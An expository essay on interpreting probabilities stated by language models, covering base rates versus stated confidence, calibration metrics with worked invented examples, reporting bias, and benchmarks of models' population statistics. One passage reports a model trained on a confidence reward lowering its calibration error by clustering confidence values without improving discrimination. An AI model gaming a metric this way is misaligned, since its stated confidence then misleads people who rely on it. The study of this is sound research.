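# Consistency of language model statements about base rates and their own confidence

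## Two meanings of probability and how a stated number is checked

A language model writes text one piece at a time, computing a probability for every piece that could come next. The text itself often contains numbers that look like probabilities, and these are of two kinds. One is a base rate, the share of a population that has some property. The other is the model's stated confidence, which is how likely it says its answer is to be correct. Someone who reads "70 percent" may have trouble telling which kind it is, and evidence that would prove one wrong often has no bearing on the other.

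Suppose a user asks how likely a 45-year-old woman with a body mass index of 32 is to have diabetes, and the model answers "about 12 percent" (an invented figure). The simplest interpretation is that 12 percent is a base rate, meaning that 120 of every 1,000 women of that age and body mass index in some country have diabetes. A good health survey could confirm or refute that.

But the user may well have a particular woman in mind and want the probability that she has diabetes. This can differ from 12 percent even when the survey figure is exactly right, for example, if her mother has diabetes or a blood test last month came back normal.

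If the user then asks how sure the model is, it might answer "70 percent". This number is the model's stated confidence that the true share lies near 12 percent, say within two percentage points, not any woman's chance of having diabetes. If further evidence raised that confidence to 95 percent, the number of women with diabetes would not change.

The model also gives each possible next piece of text a token probability, which depends on the text so far. After the word "about", the piece "12" might have had a token probability of 0.35, with the rest spread over "10", "15", "one" (as in "one in eight") and many others. "One in eight" and "12 percent" make nearly the same claim about diabetes, but the model divides probability between them because they are different strings of text. The 0.35 is therefore not a share of women, and it can't be treated as a measure of how sure the model is without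 further argument.

### Frequency and degree of belief

Two philosophical accounts of probability matter most here. On the frequency account, a probability is how often an outcome occurs in a defined class of cases, called the reference class. The simplest version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes it, identifies the probability of an attribute with the proportion of actual cases in a finite class that have it. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn wrote of the proportion of male and female births that "probability is nothing but that proportion". A base rate is a probability in this sense, and its advantage is that one can measure it by counting cases.

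The account has trouble with single cases. A coin tossed once and then melted down has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair or bent it was. The same problem arises for an election, which happens only once. The woman in the example, taken as a class of one, has a frequency of diabetes of 0 or 1, which doesn't help a user who wants to know whether she should see a doctor. The account also treats some ratios as probabilities that nobody would regard as such. In the encyclopedia entry's example, a class consists of the entry's author, the Eiffel Tower, Mount Everest and a sandcastle. Half the members are under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that the author has a probability of one half of being under seven feet tall.

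The frequentist mathematician Richard von Mises defined probability as the limit of a frequency in an endless sequence of trials, and held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that, by the same reasoning, the phrase has no meaning for a million people either, because a million is finite.

On the rival account, a probability is a degree of belief, or credence, which is how strongly someone believes a claim. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti defined it in terms of betting. Believing to degree 0.12 that the woman has diabetes roughly means regarding 12 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays a dollar if she has it and nothing if she does not. The definition has well-known defects, because people refuse bets and a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. But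 it gives meaning to the probability of a single case, which the frequency account struggles to do.

The degree-of-belief view has its own weakness, which is arbitrariness. The permissive form that de Finetti favoured requires only that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, which makes them coherent, and change in a set way when new evidence arrives. Someone who starts at 0.12 for diabetes must give 0.88 to its absence, but could just as well have started at 0.97 and given 0.03 to its absence. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a person who is certain that the very sentence on the page rules the universe, which the theory allows. The theory lacks an equivalent of truth, a standard for checking a degree of belief against the world.

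Ramsey imagined a person who habitually judges yellow toadstools to be unwholesome, and asked how strongly that person ought to believe that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome. He answered that the best degree of belief will in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. A frequency can therefore be the standard for a belief, even though the two are different things.

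### From a known share to one person

The step from a frequency in a class to a belief about one of its members is called direct inference. The encyclopedia gives it as a rule for any rational agent with degrees of belief P:

P(A, given that the relative frequency of A is x) = x

In the example, someone who knows that 12 percent of such women have diabetes, and knows nothing else relevant, should believe to degree 0.12 that this woman has it.

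David Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) develops a rule closely related to this one and is more careful about what "nothing else" means. In its example, a coin will be tossed at noon. Someone who is sure that the chance of heads is 50 percent should believe to degree 50 percent that the coin will land heads. This holds even if they learn that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, as long as they remain sure of the chance, because past tosses matter only as evidence about the chance. But if a fairly reliable witness reports after noon that the coin landed heads, the person's degree of belief should be close to 100 percent, even though the chance just before noon was 50 percent.

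Lewis called the general rule the Principal Principle. Let C be any reasonable starting set of degrees of belief, X the proposition that the chance of A at a given time is x, and E any other evidence that is compatible with X and *admissible* at that time. Then

C(A, given X and E) = x

Admissible evidence, such as the record of past tosses, bears on the outcome only through the outcome's chance. The witness's report is inadmissible because it bears on the outcome directly. Lewis remarked that the principle is empty if no evidence is admissible and contradicts itself if all evidence is. He gave conditions that usually suffice for admissibility but no definition, and Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, objected that philosophers still did not agree on what should count as admissible.

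The 12 percent in the diabetes question is a frequency, and direct inference is the rule that applies it to the woman. The Principal Principle does not apply to the question as it stands, because it concerns chance. Lewis meant by chance something that belongs to a single event, and he distinguished it from frequency because a run of tosses with the same chance of heads could produce any frequency. He also held that the past is no longer chancy. The woman already has diabetes or does not, so on his account the chance is now 1 or 0. If the user had asked whether she will develop diabetes within ten years, there might be a chance in Lewis's sense. His proviso is useful in either case, because a diagnosis in her medical file would override the base rate as the witness's report overrides the coin's chance of heads.

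Lewis's questionnaire ends with a person who is unsure of the chance itself. The person is 27 percent confident that the chance of heads is 50 percent, 22 percent confident that it is 35 percent, and 51 percent confident that it is 80 percent. Their confidence in heads should be the weighted average, which is 62 percent. A stated confidence and a base rate should be combined in the same way. Suppose someone is 70 percent confident that 12 percent of women have diabetes and 30 percent confident that the share is 20 percent. Their confidence that a particular woman has diabetes should then be 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.20, or 14.4 percent. Multiplying only 0.7 by 0.12, to get 8.4 percent, would be wrong because it assumes that she has no chance of having diabetes if the 12 percent figure is incorrect.

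A harder problem for direct inference, called the reference class problem, is that one person belongs to many classes. The encyclopedia's example is the probability that its author will live to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and the share who reach 80 presumably differs among these groups. In the invented country of the diabetes example, 12 percent of women of the given age and build have the disease, but the share might be 30 percent among those who have a parent with diabetes and 7.5 percent among the rest. All three figures are correct, so the user has to decide which one to adopt for the woman, whose mother has diabetes.

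The natural advice is to take the narrowest class for which good figures exist. In that case 30 percent replaces 12. But each added detail leaves fewer women to count, and the narrowest class of all contains only her. One might say instead that the right class is the one that reflects all the relevant evidence. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, grants that this is the intuitive answer and then points to the catch, which is that nobody can say what counts as relevant without already relying on probabilities. There may be no general solution. In practice a base rate is only as informative as the description of the class that comes with it, and an answer of "12 percent" that leaves out the age, the build or the country is hard to check at all. (A model's stated confidence has a reference class too, since an answer also belongs to many classes of answers.)

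### Calibration

A survey can establish a base rate, but it can't establish whether a stated confidence is correct. A single correct answer doesn't show that 70 percent was the right degree of confidence in it. To check stated confidence, one can collect many such statements.

The statistician A. P. Dawid described the method with weather forecasts in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). For all the days on which a forecaster gave a probability of rain close to some value, such as 30 percent, one finds the proportion on which it rained. One then repeats this for other values and plots the proportions against the forecasts. The forecaster is well calibrated if the points lie on the diagonal, meaning that it rained on 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and likewise for the other values. Dawid cited evidence that experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated.

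Calibration also uses frequencies, but its requirements are looser than those of the frequency account. As Dawid noted, it does not need repeated trials under constant conditions, and nobody has to find a set of days alike in every relevant respect to define the "true" probability of rain on one of them. The events need only share the probability that the forecaster gave them. By Dawid's account, earlier theoretical studies of calibration had mostly dealt with assessing seemingly unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. The method suits language models because their answers also cover unrelated subjects.

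The check has to come from outside the forecaster. Dawid's main theorem shows that a forecaster who makes a series of predictions, learns each outcome, and follows the laws of probability must assign probability one to being well calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. Dawid considered this an embarrassment for the theory of coherent belief, because no realistic forecaster would be so sure.

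### Three measures on the same ten answers

Researchers score a model by reducing its calibration plot to one or two numbers. Suppose a model estimates the share of adults with diabetes in ten countries and states its confidence in each estimate. An estimate counts as correct if it falls within two percentage points of the survey figure. The results below are invented.

| Stated confidence | Outcome | Number of answers | Squared error of each |
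|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | correct | 4 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | wrong | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | correct | 2 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | wrong | 3 | 0.36 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − mean confidence|

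Of the five answers at 0.9, four are correct, so the gap is |0.8 − 0.9| = 0.1. Of the five at 0.6, two are correct, and the gap is |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.2. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. In both groups the confidence is too high.

Ten answers are far too few to judge whether a model is well calibrated. Even if each answer given at 0.9 confidence had an independent 90 percent chance of being right, a set of five would include at least one wrong answer about 41 percent of the time. Real confidence values also vary more than these, so researchers have to choose how wide a range of values to group together, and that choice can change the ECE.

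The Brier score needs no groups. With c for the confidence in an answer, z for the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and N for the number of answers, it is the mean squared difference:

Brier score = (1/N) × sum of (c − z)²

The squared errors in the table add up to 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.25. Dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.225, where lower is better. For a group of answers with the same confidence c, of which a share a is correct, the mean squared error equals (c − a)² + a(1 − a). The first term is a penalty for poor calibration. The second remains even when calibration is perfect, and it is small only when nearly all the answers in the group are correct or nearly all are wrong. In the example the two terms average 0.025 and 0.20, so poor calibration accounts for one ninth of the score.

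AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a name inherited from radar) measures discrimination, that is, how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a correct answer picked at random has a higher confidence than a wrong answer picked at random, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (correct answers × wrong answers)

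Pairing each of the six correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence, 0.9 against 0.6, in 12 pairs and the lower confidence in two. The other ten pairs are ties, four at 0.9 and six at 0.6. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose the model instead states 0.6, its overall accuracy, as its confidence in all ten answers. The answers then form one group whose mean confidence equals its share correct, so the ECE is zero. The AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is tied. Another remedy, which Dawid described as a common suggestion, is to replace each original stated value with the frequency observed for it, so that 0.9 becomes 0.8 and 0.6 becomes 0.4.

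| Confidence attached to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as first stated | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4, after correction | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

ECE alone ranks the model that attaches 0.6 to everything above the model whose confidence partly separated good answers from bad ones. The Brier score ranks them more sensibly here, but it would not have if the overconfidence in the original answers had been worse. Researchers usually report AUROC alongside ECE to guard against such misleading rankings. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with a reward that subtracted the squared error of its stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. They attribute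 this to the model moving between a few dominant confidence values until its average confidence matched its accuracy.

Dawid had made the same observation about rain. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated, but the forecasts are not good. In the diabetes example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 women of the given age and build have a parent with diabetes. Sixty of those 200 have the disease, and so do 60 of the other 800. A model that gives 0.12 for every woman is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that gives 0.30 to those with an affected parent and 0.075 to the rest. But the first has an AUROC of 0.5 and the second about 0.67. Both models use a correct reference class, and calibration over the whole group does not show which class is the better choice.

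A stricter form of the test can distinguish the two models. In Dawid's theorem, the average forecast has to match the observed proportion in any large enough set of cases that someone selects using only what the forecaster knew beforehand. If the model knew each woman's family history, a tester may select the 200 women with an affected parent. The base-rate model fails because its average forecast for these women is 0.12, while the observed proportion is 0.30. The family-history model passes, but it could fail if the tester selected by blood pressure.

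## What training on mixed text teaches a model about probability

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it predicts a large collection of text one token, or piece of text, at a time. The penalty for each prediction, called log loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and 2.30 if it was 0.1. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

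### Why token probabilities approach text frequencies

Suppose the same opening words occur many times in the collection, and a fraction f_i of the occurrences continue with piece i. If the model gives that piece the probability q_i, its average loss at this point is

L(q) = −Σ f_i log q_i

A model whose probabilities equal the frequencies would have the loss L(f). The difference between the two is

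L(q) − L(f) = Σ f_i log(f_i ÷ q_i)

The logarithm of x is never less than 1 − 1/x, so each term in the sum is at least f_i − q_i. The frequencies and the probabilities each add up to 1, so these lower bounds add up to zero. The difference therefore can't be negative, and it is zero only if every q_i equals f_i. This means log loss is lowest when token probabilities match the frequencies of continuations in the text. Statisticians call the difference the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and use it to measure how far one distribution is from another.

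Suppose 60 percent of the documents that state an invented disease's prevalence (its base rate) put it at 10 percent, and the other 40 percent put it at 15 percent. The token probabilities that minimize average loss are then 0.6 for "10" and 0.4 for "15", which give a loss of 0.67. A model that gave 0.9 to "10" and 0.1 to "15" would have an average loss of 0.98, and one that gave "15" no probability would have an infinite loss.

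The 60/40 split measures how many documents give each figure, not the prevalence. It would be the same if the true figure were 15 percent and most documents were out of date, if the two figures came from different countries, or if both surveys were poor and the true figure were 7 percent. Averaging the two figures with these weights gives 12 percent, which appears in none of the documents. Lewis's rule for someone unsure of a chance would support such an average if 0.6 and 0.4 were degrees of belief, but they are shares of documents.

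The training loss depends only on what the documents say, so it does not push the 0.6 towards the chance that "10 percent" is right. Across many questions on which the documents split 60/40, the majority figure might be correct 90 times in 100 if most of the minority figures were typing errors, or only 30 times if most of the majority figures were old. The split probably still has some value as a guide, because agreement among documents is usually some evidence of truth.

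The derivation is idealised, because training text rarely repeats exactly the same opening words and a real model has to generalise from similar ones. The frequencies also depend on the context. After "the latest national survey found a prevalence of", the documents might continue with "15" in 95 percent of cases, and a well-trained model would give "15" a probability of about 95 percent. A model can therefore give the same figure very different token probabilities depending on how the user words the question.

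### Four kinds of text about how common something is

The example so far uses only printed statistics, but most text relevant to how common something is contains no figures. In writing about mosquitoes and malaria, a health agency's report may give the share of trapped mosquitoes that carried the parasite, while a traveller's blog describes a single bite and the fever that followed. A school textbook says that mosquitoes carry malaria, and someone on a forum writes that they are "90 percent sure" their own bites are harmless.

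A model can learn a base rate most directly from the report, by learning which figure follows the description of a place and a year. The blog gives it one case, and more blogs would give it more cases, but people seldom blog about bites that didn't make them ill. The textbook links mosquitoes with malaria without indicating that only a small share of mosquitoes carry it.

The forum poster based "90 percent sure" on their own knowledge of the bites. A model that learns to write "90" in such a sentence has learned how sure people claim to be in that situation, without assessing its own knowledge. Later training can tie such phrases to the model's own record of right and wrong answers. The people who post are also a selected group. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) gives the example of programming forums, where experts post solutions and the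 many readers who don't know the answer post nothing. A model trained on the replies gets few examples of "I don't know", even for questions most readers couldn't answer.

These sources don't have to conflict during training, because each comes with its own context. A low percentage fits after "of the mosquitoes trapped that year", and a mention of fever fits after "two weeks after the bite". The sources conflict when a user asks a question without that context, such as "Do mosquitoes carry malaria, and how worried should I be?", because it resembles the beginning of all four kinds of text.

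### Reporting bias

People write about what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows. This is called reporting bias, and it makes the frequency of something in text differ from its frequency in the world. Colour is the standard example. A writer who sees a white sheep calls it "a sheep", but is quite likely to call a black one "a black sheep".

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 1 percent of sheep are black, and that writers mention the colour of a black sheep 30 percent of the time but the colour of a white one only 1 percent of the time (all three figures are invented). For every 10,000 sheep in the text there are 30 mentions of a black one and 99 of a white one. Black sheep then make up 23 percent of the mentions of colour. In general,

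odds in text = odds in the world × (reporting rate of the unusual case ÷ reporting rate of the usual case)

Here the odds are 1 to 99 in the world but 30 to 99 in text. A model that has learned only from mentions of colour can't correct for this, because it would need to know the two reporting rates, and the text doesn't record the colours that nobody mentioned. But one sentence in an encyclopedia saying that nearly all sheep are white contains more information about the base rate than thousands of stories about individual sheep, though the log loss gives it no extra weight for that.

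Text can also exaggerate the usual case. Scholten and colleagues cite work from 2016 and 2023 which found that language models were three to six times more likely to associate "he" than "she" with prestigious professions such as doctor. That gap is wider than the one in employment statistics. If writers only over-reported exceptions, women doctors would be over-represented. The finding suggests that stereotypes and repetition can outweigh the tendency to report unusual cases, but it doesn't show how much of the gap was in the text and how much training added. So one can't correct a model's figures by assuming that rare things are always overstated.

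### Generalisations and prevalence ratings

"Ducks lay eggs" is a generic, a statement about a kind that gives no number. Nearly everyone accepts it, though only adult females lay eggs. Most people accept "lions have manes" but reject "lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. A model that learned base rates by treating every generic as meaning "most" would make large errors.

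In October 2026 Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, tested whether models keep the two apart. They asked twelve models to rate how acceptable each generic was, from −3 to +3. They also asked for its prevalence, as the chance from 0 to 100 that a member of the kind has the property, and for its cue validity, which is how likely something with the property is to belong to the kind. The models included six small open ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four larger ones such as GPT-4.1, and two recent reasoning models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. For comparison they had human ratings of 84 generics, which Ryu, Yang and Park had published in 2022. For the 64 of these that attribute a feature to a kind, the human ratings fit the rule

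A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

where A is acceptability, P prevalence and C cue validity on a scale from −3 to +3. Suppose someone gives "mosquitoes carry malaria" a prevalence of 5 and a cue validity of 2.5. The rule predicts an acceptability of about 1.2. With a prevalence of 50 and a cue validity of −1, "lions are male" gets about −0.5. (The ratings are invented, the coefficients are not.) The property that is ten times rarer makes the more acceptable generic because it sets the kind apart.

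The models' ratings followed the same pattern less clearly. In most models, the interaction between prevalence and cue validity had the right sign but was too weak to be statistically significant on the 64 items. The two factors explained 55 percent of the variance in people's ratings and between 3 and 42 percent in each model's. The best single predictor of whether a model accepted a statement was whether it judged the statement factually accurate, but models still rejected up to a quarter of the statements they rated accurate. Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, despite its high prevalence.

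So whether a model accepts a generic is poor evidence of the base rate it would state. The prevalence ratings are better evidence. Averaged within each group of models, they correlated with people's ratings at 0.79 to 0.87. But people's ratings are impressions rather than counts, and a model that had picked up a common misconception about ducks would score just as well. The comparison therefore tests agreement with people, and only indirectly tests knowledge of the world.

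The same study has more direct evidence on text frequency. For the six small models, Abassy and colleagues also measured how probable the words "carry malaria" were after "Mosquitoes", without asking a question. These token probabilities agreed less well with people's acceptability ratings than the models' answers did. They suggest this is probably because token probabilities also reflect how common and how long the words are, and how often people write such statements.

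They then put "All", "Most" or "Some" in front of each generic and recorded which quantifier made the property most probable. This did track prevalence, with "All" fitting the most common properties best and "Some" the least common. Because only the quantifier changes, most of the effect of word frequency should cancel out. A model's token probabilities can therefore contain information about how common a property is in the world, even where the raw probabilities are misleading.

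An intervention on the models' internal states suggests that prevalence affects their acceptability judgments and isn't just a number they produce when asked. For each factor, the researchers found a direction in the numbers a model computes as it reads the question, then shifted those numbers along it. Shifting them along the prevalence direction raised the acceptability rating by 0.47 to 1.82 points per unit, depending on the model, while a random direction changed it by at most 0.11.

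### Stated probabilities against counts from a corpus

Abassy and colleagues compared models with people, whereas Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared models with text in an appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). The paper is about a prompting method in which the user asks for several answers, each with a probability, instead of a single answer. For the comparison, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used the request "Name a US state". The models' training text isn't public, so they used RedPajama, an open collection of about 900 million web documents, as a stand-in and counted the names of the fifty states in it.

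The researchers asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet 500 times for a single state, and also asked for a plain list of all possible answers and for all possible answers with their probabilities. They averaged the results of the last two requests over ten trials. A plain list names each state once, so it gives each an equal share of 2 percent. The table gives the KL divergence of the lists and of the stated probabilities from the corpus counts and from equal shares.

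| Model | Request | KL from corpus counts | KL from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | plain list | 0.438 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4.1 | list with probabilities | 0.132 | 0.352 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | plain list | 0.438 | 0.000 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | list with probabilities | 0.122 | 0.412 |

The stated probabilities were much closer to the corpus counts than to equal shares, and closed about 70 percent of the gap that the plain list left. Asking for one state at a time did far worse, because both models kept naming a few states such as California and Texas. The reported divergences from the corpus are 14.9 and 16.2, while those from equal shares are only 0.51 and 0.89. It is hard to see how the same formula could give both pairs for the same fifty states, so little can be concluded from the size of the larger figures.

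Zhang and colleagues explain the favourites by what happens after pretraining. Developers usually train a chat model further on human preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer text that is typical. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, raters gave higher marks for helpfulness to the answer that a pretrained model found more probable. The paper shows that if the reward contains such a bonus, with weight α, and training holds the model near its pretrained version with strength β, then among equally good answers the ideal result is

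new probability ∝ (pretrained probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive bonus makes γ greater than 1, which raises the probability of whatever was already most probable. A γ of 2 turns the 60/40 split over the disease into 69/31, and a γ of 5 turns it into 88/12, although neither the documents nor the evidence about the disease has changed. After this stage, a token probability may not even match a frequency in the text.

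The stated probabilities in the test recovered text frequency, and Zhang and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept on a simple task. Jhang (2026) points out in *Hearsay or Fact?* that the test's target is how often an answer occurs, not the probability that an event happens. "Name a US state" has no correct distribution in the world, so it can't show what a model does when text and world disagree. A search for "Washington" or "Georgia" presumably also finds the capital and the country, which would inflate the counts for those states. People also write more about populous states, so a model that stated each state's share of the US population might do fairly well too.

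The result is more troubling for a question with a right answer. Suppose a user asks for the possible values of the disease's prevalence, each with its probability. If the model does what it did with the states, it will state about 60 percent for "10 percent" and 40 percent for "15 percent". The user will naturally take these as the model's confidence in each figure, but they are the shares of documents that give each figure. Nobody has shown that models do this for prevalence, and the state names are a single, easy case. But the probabilities would look exactly like stated confidence, and only a check against survey results could show whether they really expressed it.

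### Metacognitive myopia

Scholten and colleagues propose a general theory of why such numbers are wrong, borrowed from the psychologist Klaus Fiedler. Fiedler argued that people use the information in front of them quite accurately but barely consider where it came from or how valid it is, which he called metacognitive myopia. Scholten and colleagues argue that language models likewise learn the statistics of text well, but become biased because the text is a skewed sample of the world and the models have no process for noticing and correcting the skew.

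The theory lists five symptoms:

- The model can't disregard information from invalid sources.
- It treats repeated information as additional evidence.
- It neglects base rates when a prompt restricts the sample of text that it draws on.
- It favours an option because more text exists about it.
- It confuses patterns in a whole population with patterns in its subgroups.

Scholten and colleagues regard the first three as comparatively well established and the last two as exploratory.

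Repetition is the symptom most closely related to the log-loss result. Suppose that the documents giving 10 percent all copy one press release, while those giving 15 percent draw on eight separate surveys. A careful reader would lean towards 15, but the loss is still lowest when the model assigns "10" a probability of 0.6. Developers reduce the problem by removing many duplicates before training, but rewritten news stories are harder to detect than exact copies. Scholten and colleagues cite an estimate that only a third of online news articles are original content.

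Their example of the third symptom is an election in which the press has written twice as much about the governing party as about the opposition, with the same ratio of good to bad for both. A voter who asks a model for the advantages of each party gets more material in favour of the governing party, and one who asks for the disadvantages gets more against it. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how a model could reflect its training text accurately and still lead two users to opposite conclusions.

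The theory's strongest claim, that a model repeats what its training text repeats, already follows from the log loss. The theory adds the claim that models have no means of correction, which is too strong if taken literally. Jhang gave models a premise and a hypothesis and asked for the hypothesis's probability before and after a new piece of information, presented either as something "you learned" or as something "someone said". Across 15 configurations, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and several open models, the probability moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of them, it moved 2 to 9 points less when the information was hearsay. These models do take some account of the source when the prompt mentions it.

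The test cannot show whether the models discount hearsay by the right amount, because it has no standard for that. The experiment also used a source named in the prompt, whereas the theory is mainly about training text, where the origin of a claim may be lost. Two other 2026 studies that Jhang reviews are more favourable to the theory. Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred institutional sources to individuals and social media, but reversed this preference when a less credible source's claim appeared several times. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on popularity as on reliability.

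## How accurately models state population statistics

The simplest way to check a base rate stated by a model is to compare it with survey data. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions, the newest model being from late 2025. The questions drew equally on a personality questionnaire, the US health survey NHANES, a collection of national health statistics and job data from the website Glassdoor. One asked what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers calculated the correct answers from raw data and chose figures that don't appear in published sources, so that a model could not simply repeat a number from its training text.

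Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were the most accurate models, with median errors of 16 to 24 percent of the true figure. For a disease with a true prevalence of 12 percent, an error of that size means an answer of roughly 9 or 15 percent. Gemini's best result came from a setting in which it gave no valid answer to a fifth of the questions, probably the harder ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-nano had median errors of 78 to 93 percent. More reasoning before answering did not consistently improve accuracy.

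For questions answered with a percentage, Hobor and colleagues also compared the models' estimates with a constant guess of 50 percent. The models were closer than this guess to the true figure on 89 percent of the personality questions but only 61 percent of the NHANES questions. Their median estimate for NHANES was 18 percent, while the median true figure was 40 percent. Reporting bias could explain low estimates for such common conditions, but the researchers did not test for it.

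### Reading a share off an answer and asking for it outright

A national figure is of limited use to someone asking about a 45-year-old woman. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that tests whether models also know how a figure varies among groups. It uses ten US datasets: the American Community Survey, three surveys of health and medical spending, surveys of drug use, household finances and social attitudes, and official figures on degrees, occupations and arrests.

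The benchmark has 169 tasks. The paper calls 75 of them low-dimensional, meaning that an outcome varies with one characteristic, such as party affiliation by age. The other 94 are high-dimensional, with a yes-or-no outcome and two to five characteristics, such as diabetes by age, sex and income.

Plečko and colleagues obtained a model's figures in two ways. The first is to ask about a person and read the population share off the token probabilities:

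*Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana? A. yes B. no*

If the model gives "A" a token probability of 0.01 and "B" 0.03, the method calculates the share of users for "A" as 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.03), or 25 percent. Because models may favour the first or last option, the researchers repeated the question with the answers in different orders and averaged the results.

The second method is to ask the model directly for the probability. The model chooses among 22 options: 0 percent, 100 percent, and twenty bands of five percentage points between them. The method takes the option with the highest token probability, using the midpoint if that option is a band.

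The score depends on the distance between the model's shares and the survey's:

distance = sum over groups of (group's share of the population) × sum over answers of |true share − model's share|

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance ÷ baseline's distance), or 0 if this is negative

One baseline gives every possible answer the same probability. For yes-or-no outcomes, a second baseline gives every group 0 percent if the overall share is at most half, and 100 percent otherwise. A model scores zero if its distance from the survey equals that of the closer baseline, and gets full marks if its distance is no larger than the survey's sampling error could produce.

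This zero point is hard to beat when an outcome is rare. If 12 percent of a population has diabetes, a baseline of 0 percent is off by 12 points. A model that states 20 percent is off by 8 points and scores 33 out of 100, and a model that states 24 percent or more scores zero.

The best average scores with the first method were 22 on the low-dimensional tasks and 17 on the high-dimensional ones, compared with 41 and 33 with the second. The models compared were mostly small or medium-sized open ones, such as Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Phi-4. Plečko and colleagues conclude that models don't naturally learn real-world statistics.

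The first method can't support that conclusion, because it assumes that a model's answers about one person should vary the way people do. Suppose that 25 percent of 16-year-olds have tried marijuana and that a model has learned this. Its best answer about an unspecified 16-year-old is "no", which is right 75 percent of the time. Answering "yes" a quarter of the time would be right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). A model trained to give correct answers should therefore put nearly all its token probability on "no", and the method will give an estimate near 0 percent. That is 25 points from the truth, as far off as both baselines, so the model scores zero despite having learned the right figure.

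The assumption is more reasonable for a model that has only learned to predict text. If the text contained many 16-year-olds answering this question, log loss would pull the token probabilities towards a 25/75 split. But the pretrained versions of the tested models did no better on the high-dimensional tasks than the versions trained to follow instructions. Either the objection explains only part of the low scores or ordinary text contains too few such answers. (Whether a model can answer "yes" a quarter of the time on request is a separate ability.)

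The second method largely meets the objection, since a model that can state the share correctly gains nothing by choosing "0%". The best scores roughly doubled, which suggests that much of the apparent ignorance came from how the questions were asked. Smaller problems remain, because the researchers didn't vary the order of the 22 options and the bands are too wide for very rare outcomes. If the true share is 1 percent, neither "0%" nor "0%–5%", which counts as 2.5 percent, can score above zero. Finer bands might not have helped much, because models' estimates are coarse and tend towards common numbers, as Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Always Tell Me The Odds*. These problems seem unlikely to account for most of the missing 59 points.

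### The overall average as a rival

Plečko and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on 63 of the high-dimensional tasks, asking them directly for the probability. Both did better than the open models. The researchers then scored a rule that assigns the survey's overall average to every group, so that a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old get the same probability of diabetes. The rule averaged 46 out of 100. They write that if the scale were reset so that this rule scored zero, all the models would score close to zero.

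*Population Fidelity* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated survey answers. It compared models with a baseline that predicts the same central answer for every demographic group. The models beat this baseline in 157 of 4,440 comparisons, or 3.5 percent.

These baselines take their average from the survey itself, so using them requires knowing the survey's result. A model can also score lower than they do even when it gets the differences between groups right. In the invented diabetes example, 30 percent of the 200 women with an affected parent have diabetes, and 7.5 percent of the other 800 do. Stating 12 percent for everyone is off by 7.2 points on average, which gives a score of 40. A model that states 40 and 17.5 percent gets the difference between the groups exactly right but scores 17, because both figures are ten points too high.

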